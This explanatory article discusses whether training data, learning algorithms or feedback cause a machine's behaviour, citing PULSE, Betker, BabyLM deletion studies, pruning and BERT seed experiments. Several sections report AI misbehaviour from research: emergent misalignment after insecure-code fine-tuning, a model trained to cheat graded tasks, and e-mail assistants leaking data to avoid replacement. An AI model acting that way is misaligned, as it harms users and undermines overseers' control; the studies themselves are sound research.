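# Training data, learning algorithm or feedback: how to tell what is responsible for a machine's behaviour

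## The question and the parts of a trained system

A machine-learning system is a program that gets most of its behaviour from training rather than from rules its engineers write for each case. The engineers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the system's parameters, until its outputs fit a body of examples or earn a high score. The finished system's behaviour depends on these parameters and is often hard to predict or explain. If a chatbot flatters its users, the cause may lie in the text it learned from, the learning procedure, or the ratings people gave its answers during training. An engineer who wants less flattery needs to know which, because each cause needs a different repair.

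*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) gave the question a well-known form. In this *Nature* paper, the computational social scientist Iyad Rahwan and 22 co-authors from fields including robotics, economics and biology proposed that scientists should study AI systems roughly as they study animals. One task they set for the new field was to find out whether the training data, the algorithm or a combination of the two is responsible for a particular behaviour. Just before describing this task, they list three decisions people make about a machine: which algorithm to use, which data to train it on, and what feedback to give it. Feedback needs to be considered separately now that training on ratings and rewards is a standard stage in making language models, the systems behind chatbots. The framework is still in use, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies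 it to agents, which are language models that act in the world by, for example, browsing the web or running software.

### Tinbergen's four questions

Rahwan and his co-authors borrowed their scheme from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In 1963 Tinbergen separated four questions about what animals do. Nesse (2018) arranges them in a two-by-two table in *Tinbergen's four questions*. Mechanism and development are "proximate" questions about how a trait works and how it grows in the individual. Adaptive significance (or function) and evolutionary history are questions about why the species has the trait. Rahwan and colleagues apply all four to machines, and a bird's song shows the parallel.

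| Question | Asked about a bird's song | Asked about a machine's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which nerves and muscles produce it, and what sets it off? | Which computations produce it, and which inputs trigger it? |
| Development | How did this bird come to sing it? | How did this machine acquire it? |
| Function | How does singing help the bird to survive and breed? | What does it do for users or companies that keeps the machine in use? |
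| Evolution | How did song arise in the bird's ancestors? | Which earlier designs, incentives and market forces led to it? |

The question about data, algorithm and feedback belongs mainly under development, which Tinbergen added to the three major problems of biology listed by the biologist Julian Huxley. According to *Ontogeny of collective behaviour*, Tinbergen also admitted that, for behaviour, development was hard to separate from the other problems. The same difficulty arises with machines. A company's choice of network design is part of the development of one system, but the company may choose that design because earlier systems used it, which is an answer about evolution. Both answers can be true, and Rahwan and his co-authors expected their four questions to bring complementary answers, just as a full account of a bird's song needs both the bird's learning and the history of its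 species.

"Machine behaviour" describes three ways a machine can acquire a behaviour during development. The first is through engineers' design choices, such as the wiring of a network or the value of its learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters). The second is through training stimuli that engineers choose, such as a set of images labelled by hand. The third is through the machine's own experience. For example, a trading program that learns to maximise long-term profit may pick up peculiar short-term strategies from its past actions and the market's response to them. These three correspond closely, though not perfectly, to the learning algorithm, the training data and feedback. The first, for example, also includes new hardware and software updates that engineers send to a machine already in use.

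### Definitions

*Behaviour* here means what a system does across a stated set of inputs, measured as a rate or a score. Giving strange answers in 4% of a thousand test conversations is a behaviour, while a single strange answer is not. Rahwan likes the word because it emphasises what an observer can see. In his interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, he added that it implies neither free will nor great intelligence, since biologists also speak of the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms.

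The choice of what to measure affects which causes can be found. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, a paper on testing AI agents, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. Both get the same score if only the size of the discount is measured, so anyone looking for the cause of the threats has to count the threats themselves.

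*Training data* are the examples a system learns from, including any text written by other models. A *teacher model* is a model whose outputs are used to train another model.

The *learning algorithm* is everything that turns data into a trained model. It includes the architecture (how the model's computations fit together), the training objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters), other settings, and the *random seed*, a number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Learning algorithms have *inductive biases*, tendencies to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, three points on a graph may lie on a straight line, but infinitely many curves also pass through them. An algorithm that draws the line and one that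 draws a wave through the same points will generally predict different values elsewhere.

*Feedback* consists of signals that depend on the system's own outputs, such as rewards, human ratings and users' reactions. A person who marks down the system's answer is supplying feedback, whereas labelling a photograph "cat" before training begins counts as supplying data.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

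The training of a chatbot usually starts with *pretraining*, by far the largest stage. Engineers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the objective penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −Σ log *p*(next token | all tokens before it)

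A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one chance in a hundred. The optimiser calculates which small change in the parameters would lower the loss on a batch of text, makes that change, and moves on to the next batch. Only the data and the algorithm shape the model at this stage. The loss does not count as feedback, even though it depends on the model's predictions, because the text already contains the right answer and nobody judges anything the model has written.

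A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model further on new data, examples of the desired answers, usually with the same loss. A claim that "the data" caused some behaviour can therefore refer to the vast pretraining text or to the far smaller set of example answers that people or a teacher model wrote for SFT.

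*Reinforcement learning* (RL) adds feedback. The engineers supply prompts without answers, the model writes its own, and something scores them. For code, the score may come from automatically checking whether the program passes its tests. For ordinary conversation, it often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, raising the average of *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer drawn from the model itself and *r* the reward. Many developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its state before RL began. This stage involves all three causes: the prompts are data, the update rule and the penalty belong to the algorithm, and the scores are feedback.

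In practice, developers repeat and mix stages, saving copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, as they go. Some have a model write many answers to each prompt, then fine-tune it on the ones with the highest scores. Those answers are training data, and the scores used to select them are feedback. An investigator can attribute the resulting behaviour to either, as long as they also state what they would have changed.

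### Behaviour as a function of its causes

One line holds all of this together:

behaviour = *f*(*D*, *A*, *F*, *s*, *x*)

Here *D* is the training data, *A* the learning algorithm apart from its seed, *F* the feedback, *s* the seed and *x* the present input. The seed is technically part of the algorithm, but it gets its own letter because nobody chooses it for its effects, and a difference that comes from the seed alone is due to chance. *D*, *A*, *F* and *s* determine the parameters. The parameters and the input determine the probability of each possible output. A chatbot normally picks its output at random according to these probabilities. A behaviour in the sense defined above is an average over a set of inputs.

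*F*, the feedback, stands for the rule the raters use to judge answers, rather than the ratings they give. If an engineer changes the pretraining data but keeps the same raters and instructions, the new model will write different answers and so receive different ratings, even though the raters judge exactly as before. Someone who changes the data can therefore usually hold only the rule fixed, and any change in the ratings that results from the new data counts as an effect of the data.

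### What "responsible" means

A causal claim about one of these terms is a claim about what would have happened otherwise: had this part been different and the rest the same, the behaviour would have differed. The idea goes back to David Hume. Its best-known modern version is by the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a cause is "something that makes a difference", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes him. For training data, the claim is about the size of

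*f*(*D*, *A*, *F*, *s*, *x*) − *f*(*D′*, *A*, *F*, *s*, *x*)

where *D′* is some other body of data. A *retraining experiment* measures such a difference directly, by training again with one thing changed.

Since behaviour is a rate, the effect can be partial. Suppose a chatbot endorses a false medical claim in 12 of every 100 test conversations, and an otherwise identical chatbot trained without a certain health forum's posts does so in 3. No one can say that any particular endorsement would not have happened without the forum. But under Lewis's later definition, an event depends causally on another if its chance would have been much lower without it. In his example, a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter, and a person who turns a dial that makes the explosion more likely has helped to cause it, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway.

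A causal claim about these numbers has to name the alternative it assumes. The engineers might have deleted the forum posts, so that the second model learned from less text, or replaced them with the same amount of accurate medical text. These comparisons answer different questions and could easily give different results. Philosophers who explain causes through manipulation require a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a drug that has no effect. Patients recover because somebody gave them a pill, and the experimenter credits the drug in it. If deleting the posts also shortens the training run, the engineers may similarly attribute to the missing posts a change that the shorter run caused.

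The risk is greater still without any intervention. Barometer readings correlate with storms because air pressure drives both, so moving the needle by hand doesn't bring rain. Likewise, two companies' chatbots may differ in both their training text and their manners, while the difference in manners is caused by a third factor, such as how each company instructed its raters.

The test can also miss a real cause. In a standard philosophical example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The shot killed the dictator, but the dictator would have died without it. Training can produce the same pattern. Suppose fine-tuning examples make a model polite, and the raters in the RL stage would have rewarded politeness anyway. An engineer who removes the examples and retrains still gets a polite model, and may conclude that the examples had no effect.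 Lewis's remedy was to trace the steps between cause and effect. An engineer can do something similar by testing a checkpoint saved before RL, which shows that the model was already polite. The parallel is not exact, because the second assassin had stood down before the dictator died, whereas the raters had yet to act when the checkpoint was saved. But it does show that a null result from retraining is weaker evidence than a positive one.

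### Changing the training or changing the input

Altering *D* and altering *x* are easy to confuse because both can involve giving the system different text. Altering *D* means training again, which produces a model with different parameters, whereas altering *x* changes only what the finished model is shown and leaves its parameters as they were. If a chatbot turns hostile whenever a prompt mentions a rival product, experiments with prompts can establish that the mention triggers the hostility, but not, by themselves, where the hostility came from. In Tinbergen's terms, these experiments address the behaviour's mechanism, which for Rahwan and his co-authors includes the external stimuli that trigger it, while the origin of the tendency is a matter of development. Outsiders can often study only the triggers, because companies tend to keep their code and training data secret.

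### Causal and moral responsibility

"Responsible" also has a moral sense, and finding what caused a behaviour does not settle who is morally responsible for it. Rahwan and colleagues observe that when a dog bites someone, the owner is held responsible, yet it is still worth studying why dogs bite. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has objected to describing machines as agents because it may let the people behind them avoid responsibility, a worry Rahwan acknowledged in the Quanta Magazine interview. People chose the data, the algorithm and the feedback, so tracing a behaviour to the data does not excuse whoever selected that data. From here on, "responsible" is used only in its causal sense.

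### Four views

Most answers to the question lean towards one of four views, although a person may hold one view about a machine's flattery and another about its arithmetic. Two of the views have precedents in philosophy. Locke and the empiricists held that the mind gets its content from experience, and Cherep and colleagues take from them the lesson that learned behaviour inherits the biases of its data. They also draw on Kant and the nativists, who held that the mind brings its own structure to experience, for the lesson that architectures have biases too.

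- On the view that the training data are responsible, a system mostly reproduces patterns in its examples, so different algorithms trained on the same data should end up behaving much alike.
- On the view that the learning algorithm is responsible, the data leave many solutions open, and the algorithm's inductive biases settle which of them the system adopts.
- On the view that feedback is responsible, rewards and ratings give a finished system its characteristic conduct, whatever it learned to imitate beforehand.
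- On the view that the causes cannot be separated, the effect of each depends on the state of the others (an *interaction*), so there is no fixed share of a behaviour to credit to any one of them.

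## The view that the training data are responsible

A public dispute in June 2020 produced a short statement of this view. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurry photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many sharp faces look alike once blurred, so the program cannot recover the original. It searches the pictures that a face generator called StyleGAN can produce and returns one that matches the input when shrunk. A user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. According to VentureBeat, PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair.

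Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to a critic on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020). The system they were discussing had been trained on Flickr Face HQ, which contains photographs mainly of white people. LeCun predicted that exactly the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

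This is a prediction about a retraining experiment that LeCun did not run. He is very probably right, since a generator trained only on Senegalese faces would have no white faces to learn from. The PULSE researchers soon added to their paper that StyleGAN produces white faces much more often than others. They cited a count by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of generated faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian.

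But that count covers only the generator's pictures, not the photographs it learned from. If 73% of the photographs also showed white people, the generator reproduced the proportion in its data, but if only 60% did, the algorithm exaggerated an existing imbalance. In a reply collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote that researchers had shown many times that systems can amplify a small bias in their data.

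### The replies to LeCun

Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, answered that "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She and LeCun disagreed partly because they were addressing different questions, and each could be right about their own. He was explaining why one program produced white faces, while she was talking about harm, which also depends on who uses a system and on whom. In the conference tutorial she pointed him to, she said that fairness was about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

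LeCun then said that he had meant PULSE in particular, and that architecture, training objective and deployment can cause bias too. But he also argued more broadly that data are the primary source of bias in modern networks. In older systems, engineers chose by hand which image features the program used, and their choices could favour some groups. Modern networks learn their own features from raw pixels, and he argued that choosing one generic network over another will not by itself bias a system towards people of a certain type. On this account, the less engineers build in, the more a system's behaviour depends on its training data.

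El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another AI researcher, objected that the training objective still matters. He claimed that a system trained on the entire American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, while more people might look Black if it minimised absolute error. Suppose a program must guess a skin tone on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (lightest), and ten faces fit the blurry input, seven with the value 0.8 and three with 0.2. The guess with the least squared error is the mean, 0.62, and the guess with the least absolute error is the median, 0.8. The objective therefore changes the answer even though the data are the same, as El Mhamdi said, but here absolute error gives the lighter face, the opposite of what he expected. Which objective gives the lighter face depends on the data.

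Two other replies make the causes harder to separate. LeCun had suggested showing the network each category of person equally often during training, and Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this, too, is an algorithmic choice. The procedure draws differently on the same photographs. David Ha of Google argued that as long as researchers measure progress on biased data, the most successful designs will have inductive biases suited to those data. In Tinbergen's terms, Ha's point is about evolution, because the data used to judge earlier systems can shape a ready-made algorithm that a later engineer assumes is neutral.

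### Betker's claim that models converge

James Betker went much further than LeCun in June 2023, after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), he concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." He wrote that nearly all models with enough parameters and training time reach the same point if they train on the same dataset. His example was image generators. Some build a picture piece by piece, while diffusion models start with noise and remove it in steps. Some use convolutional networks, which process small patches of an image, and others use transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In his experience, large versions of all of them produced the same images.

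There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word in the data is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A language model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76. In general, if *p* stands for the frequencies in the data and *q* for the model's probabilities,

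average loss = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first term, the entropy, depends only on the data, so no model can lower it. The second measures the mismatch between *p* and *q* and is zero only when they are equal. Any algorithm that reaches the minimum loss therefore ends with the same probabilities, whatever the model's architecture.

The argument holds only where the data supply a *p* for the model to match. Real datasets are finite, and a chatbot constantly receives prompts that are not in its training text. The loss does not directly constrain its answers to these prompts, so two models with equally low losses may answer them quite differently. Betker's conditions about parameters and training time also describe the algorithm, and a model that does not meet them need not converge with the others.

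He gave no measurements of how similar the images were, so his post is best read as testimony from someone who had watched many training runs. He also applied the claim to chatbots, writing that "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset and not to a set of parameters. For systems also trained with reinforcement learning, this works only if "dataset" includes the ratings and rewards. But those are feedback, one of the causes that the data were supposed to outweigh.

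### Removing a construction and training again

Linguists have tested the role of data more carefully, by deleting a grammatical pattern from a body of text, training a new language model on the rest, and checking whether the model learns the pattern anyway. This method, which Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald call "controlled rearing", separates direct from indirect evidence in the data. Sentences that contain a pattern are *direct* evidence for it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) defines *indirect* evidence as evidence that requires the learner to infer from other sentences what the grammar allows.

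Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days". These are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and because the adjective comes before the number. The training text was BabyLM, which has about 100 million words, roughly what a person might hear while growing up. Only 2,448 of its 11.5 million utterances (about 0.02%) contained the construction. Misra and Mahowald deleted these and repeated other sentences so that every model was trained on the same amount of text.

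Misra and Mahowald tested each model by comparing its score for a correct phrase with its scores for four damaged versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and one each without the article, the adjective and the number. The model passed an item only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of items, while models that had never seen the construction still passed 47%. A pattern-matching program might have missed some examples, so in a separate check they deliberately left 300 corrupted phrases in the text, and the results barely changed.

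The fall from 70% to 47% is an effect of the data. Much of the knowledge that survived the deletion also came from the data, but indirectly, through related constructions. Misra and Mahowald tested this by deleting those constructions as well. English speakers say "a few days", and they treat measurements as singular, as in "five miles is a long way to go". Models trained without such sentences assigned unseen phrases of the "beautiful five days" type 36.5% less probability on average. Deleting a large random portion of the text had much less effect, as did deleting phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look more closely related. Deleting the related sentences also mattered less for models that had seen the construction itself.

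Patil and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to fifteen grammatical phenomena under the name Filtered Corpus Training. They used about 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia, removing the direct evidence for one phenomenon at a time. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that this had little effect on the models' grammatical judgements. This result alone does not show whether the models learned from other sentences or their algorithm needed hardly any evidence.

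A successor, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), supplies some of the missing information. Dai, Zhou and colleagues used the same text and the same fifteen phenomena, with transformers of about 67 million parameters. They used a formula called an influence function to estimate how much each sentence had helped the model with a given phenomenon. Setting aside the direct evidence, they removed the 60,000 sentences with the highest estimates, about 2.5% of the text, and trained again from the same starting parameters with the remaining sentences in the same order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. Removing the selected sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in all five sets of models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

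A human reader can see why some of the sentences were selected. English requires "themselves", not "itself", to refer to patients, even when a long clause mentioning a couch separates the subject from the pronoun. One of the sentences that helped models with this rule was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the agreement but not the intervening clause. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by only 0.3, so the sentences helped mainly with the phenomenon they were selected for.

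Dai and colleagues found the largest losses mostly where the models had barely learned the phenomenon, and their small models, trained on Wikipedia, may not represent modern chatbots. Checking at a larger scale would take a lot of computing, as this study already required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time. Even so, the study weakens a common argument against the data view. Showing that a model never saw an example of some behaviour does not rule out that its data were responsible.

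### Fine-tuning on insecure code

A small amount of added training data can also change behaviour unrelated to the data's subject. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved chatbot to write computer code full of security holes. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the chatbot then behaved badly in general. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, gave advice on making money that involved theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Betley and his colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what a system's developers want.

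In the control condition, where the user in the examples asked for insecure code as part of a cybersecurity class, the chatbot could learn to supply it without turning hostile elsewhere. So the change must have depended on the request as well as the faulty code. A programmer who slips a security hole into a customer's software is a different sort of person from one who writes the same hole for a lesson, and pretraining text contains plenty of both. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning made the chatbot more likely to write as the first sort of person would.

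A later experiment by some of the same researchers fits this explanation. They fine-tuned a chatbot on 19th-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit, and it began to give 19th-century opinions, including that a woman's place is in the home. There was nothing about women in the fine-tuning examples, so the opinion almost certainly came from the pretraining text, and fine-tuning made the chatbot more likely to express it.

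Both results are evidence that data matter, but they also show that the strict version of the view is incomplete. The insecure code was equally consistent with a chatbot that writes bad code but is otherwise pleasant, so the direction of the change must have depended partly on what the chatbot had learned before and on how the fine-tuning procedure adjusts parameters.

Bad behaviour does not always spread from one task to others. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a version of its chatbot Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and showed it the grader. This experiment used a different starting model, different tasks and reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences kept the bad behaviour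 from spreading.

### Model Spec Midtraining

If earlier text affects how a model responds to later examples, a developer should be able to choose that response by choosing the earlier text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A Model Spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they add a stage called midtraining, in which the model learns from artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

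In one experiment, two copies of the same model, Llama 3.1-8B, received identical fine-tuning examples expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that received the documents but no cheese examples showed the intended values less strongly. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough.

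The safety experiment tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, as e-mail assistants in a fictional company. The assistant learned from its messages that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The researchers measured how often it took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spec training | 68% | 54% |
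| Fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The fall is impressive because the fine-tuning examples were short conversations, very unlike the e-mail test. However, with enough fine-tuning data that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached similarly low rates without the extra documents. Li and colleagues also found that the content of the spec mattered. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify harm, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, and adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

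Baines, Bostock and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), reconstructing the data and code that were not public. They reproduced the safety result, and in their runs with Qwen2.5-32B the harmful rate was 6% with midtraining and 44% without it.

The cheese result was shakier. They calculated whether the documents and the cheese examples did more together than the sum of their separate effects:

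*T*(both) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

Here *T* is how strongly a model shows the value in question, and a positive result means the documents changed how the model learned from the cheese examples. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginally positive and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama the combined effect appeared for pro-American values (+0.160) but not for affordability (−0.040), while in Mistral-Nemo it appeared for affordability (+0.199) but not for pro-American values (+0.010). Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

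The midtraining effect was also easy to overwrite. Baines and colleagues invented a shipping company whose AI dispatcher could follow either a charter of fair rules or the lowest price. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When they tested it on decisions where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour the lowest price cut that rate to 13%. The model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

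This result counts against measuring responsibility by the amount of data. A few examples that settled an ambiguous choice had more effect than a huge body of documents, at least on the choice of ship. The result also supports a modest version of the data view, since the 164 examples made a large difference by themselves.

### The same data under another algorithm

All of these experiments vary the data and keep the algorithm fixed, so even a large difference in results doesn't show whether a different algorithm would also have changed the result. Testing Betker's "nothing else" requires keeping the data fixed and varying the algorithm.

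Misra and Mahowald also trained much simpler programs, which predict each word from only the previous one or three, on the same BabyLM text. These programs passed none of the test items, whereas the transformers passed 70%. Changing the algorithm made a bigger difference here than deleting the construction from the training data, which lowered the score by 23 points. That doesn't make the algorithm more important in general, since a drastic enough change to either the algorithm or the data would bring any score down to chance or below. If Betker replied that such simple programs lack the capacity his claim requires, he would be conceding that capacity, which belongs to the algorithm, decides whether a model can learn the pattern at all.

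The order of training, which counts as part of the learning algorithm, is another example. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how texts about AI affect a model's behaviour, found that introducing such texts later in training consistently changed the base model's misalignment more. Two developers could therefore use the same documents and produce models that behave differently.

Baines and colleagues ran a more direct test with their shipping company. After midtraining on the charter, they trained one copy of a model on example answers to ambiguous decisions and another by reinforcement learning on decisions from the same pool. Correct answers were again compatible with either motive. With example answers, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a comparison model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both models mostly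 chose the lowest price. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheaper ship. The documents were still in some sense available to it, but the later training had changed how much they affected its choices. Reinforcement learning brings both a new update rule and a reward, so the comparison does not show which of the two weakened the documents' effect.

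## The view that the learning algorithm is responsible

LeCun had argued that the choice between generic networks does not create bias by itself. Ten months later Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, challenged this way of thinking in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021). She calls the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset "surprisingly sticky" and argues that a model's design can add to the harm. Two teams could train on the same photographs but choose different designs, and their systems could then make mistakes about different people.

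Hooker's argument is partly practical. Engineers who blame the data usually try to rebalance it, for example by showing the model more pictures of a neglected group. She argues that this works only if they know beforehand which features cause the bias and have labels for those features and for everything that can stand in for them. A bank, for example, may have no record of its customers' ethnicity, even though their postcodes reveal a good deal about it. Changing the model's design avoids much of this work, though the bank would still need some labels to check that the new design had helped.

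Hooker discusses design choices such as how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single example can affect a model. This limit does little damage to what a model learns about a common group, because thousands of examples contain the same information, but it can do more damage to what the model learns about a rare group, which may depend on a handful of examples.

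### Pruned networks

Hooker had already measured one such effect. Many networks are too big to run on a phone, so engineers prune them by setting most of their parameters to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to detect whether a person had blond hair. They pruned during training, so pruning was part of the learning algorithm, and they trained 30 models at each level of pruning to avoid mistaking luck for an effect. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%.

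The mistakes did not increase equally for men and women. The rate at which models wrongly called a man blond rose by 49.54%, while the rate for women rose by 6.32%. Hooker and colleagues connect this to the training pictures, of which 14% showed blond women and only 0.85% blond men. On their account, a network with few parameters left preserves accuracy on common features at the expense of rare ones.

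These percentages are relative to a low starting point, since the rate for men rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%. Total error rose by about 25% for both men and women, because the pruned models also more often classified blond women as not blond. The difference by age was clearer, with total error rising by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. The photographs were the same throughout, so pruning caused these changes, though the make-up of the data probably influenced who was affected.

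### Models that exaggerate their data

Goldberg replied to LeCun that systems can amplify a small bias in their data. A standard demonstration is *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a program on imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with the activity and who is doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures, but the program labelled only 16% of cooks in new pictures as men.

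To measure this across many activities, Zhao and colleagues define a bias score, which for women and cooking is

*b* = (pictures of women cooking) / (pictures of women or men cooking)

Amplification is the score in the program's predictions minus the score in the training data. Cooking is an extreme case, with an amplification of about 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. The average was 0.05 over all 212 activities and 0.072 over those where one sex made up at least 70% of the examples. Only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification.

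A program can exaggerate in this way without having learned anything false. For example, a program might be given 100 cooking pictures, 33 of them of men, with the cook's face hidden in half of the pictures of each sex. It guesses "woman" whenever the face is hidden, because that is right two times in three, and so labels only the 16 or 17 visible men as men. The share of hidden faces is invented, but the result is close to what Zhao and colleagues found.

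In this example the program's probabilities match the data exactly, as they should if Betker is right that models converge. The exaggeration comes from always giving the most probable answer. If the program instead picked its answers at random according to the probabilities, it would label about 33 cooks as men. Engineers choose how the program picks its answers, and they can change this without changing the data or retraining the program. Zhao and colleagues added a constraint that kept the proportions in the predictions close to those in the training set. It raised the share of male cooks to 20% and cut average amplification by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

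### Two rules that fit the same examples

A dataset can also fail to determine a model's behaviour even when the model fits it perfectly. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The program could answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first, or it could work out who did what to whom.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Answer from shared words | Answer from grammar |
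|---|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Yes | Yes |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | No | No |
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | Yes | No |

Suppose the training set contains only the pairs about turning and outwitting. Both rules answer these correctly, so the loss doesn't favour either, but they give different answers about the doctor and the lawyer. If the algorithm tends to find rules that ignore word order, the program will wrongly answer yes, and if it tends to find rules about subjects and objects, the program will answer no. This tendency is the algorithm's inductive bias. Engineers could resolve the ambiguity by adding the doctor and lawyer example to the training set, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

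### One hundred copies of BERT

Real training sets leave the same choice open. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's 2018 language model BERT on this task 100 times. Every copy began with the same pretrained parameters and learned from the same dataset, MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting parameters of a small added component that gave the answer.

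All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, which uses new sentence pairs of the same kind. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, HANS, which includes many pairs on which shortcuts such as counting shared words give the wrong answer. On pairs that swap subject and object, like the pair about the doctor and the lawyer, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A copy that scores 0% has learned to follow the shared-words rule, or something very like it, every time.

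The spread was much smaller in most of the other categories. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Betker's "nothing else", since the dataset was identical in all 100 runs. But it doesn't give much support to the idea that engineers' design choices determine behaviour either, because the design was also identical and the runs differed only by chance. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training has many solutions with equally low loss, and that BERT's inductive biases are too weak to lead it to the same one each time.

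Later work fits this explanation. Training can be pictured as walking downhill on a landscape where each place is a setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that used grammar and the copies that counted words lie in separate valleys.

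In other cases, a network's architecture can determine which rule it learns. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained six types of network, 100 times each, on an artificial training set that fitted two rules. Some types consistently learned the same rule, while others learned either one, depending on the seed.

### Seeds in pretraining

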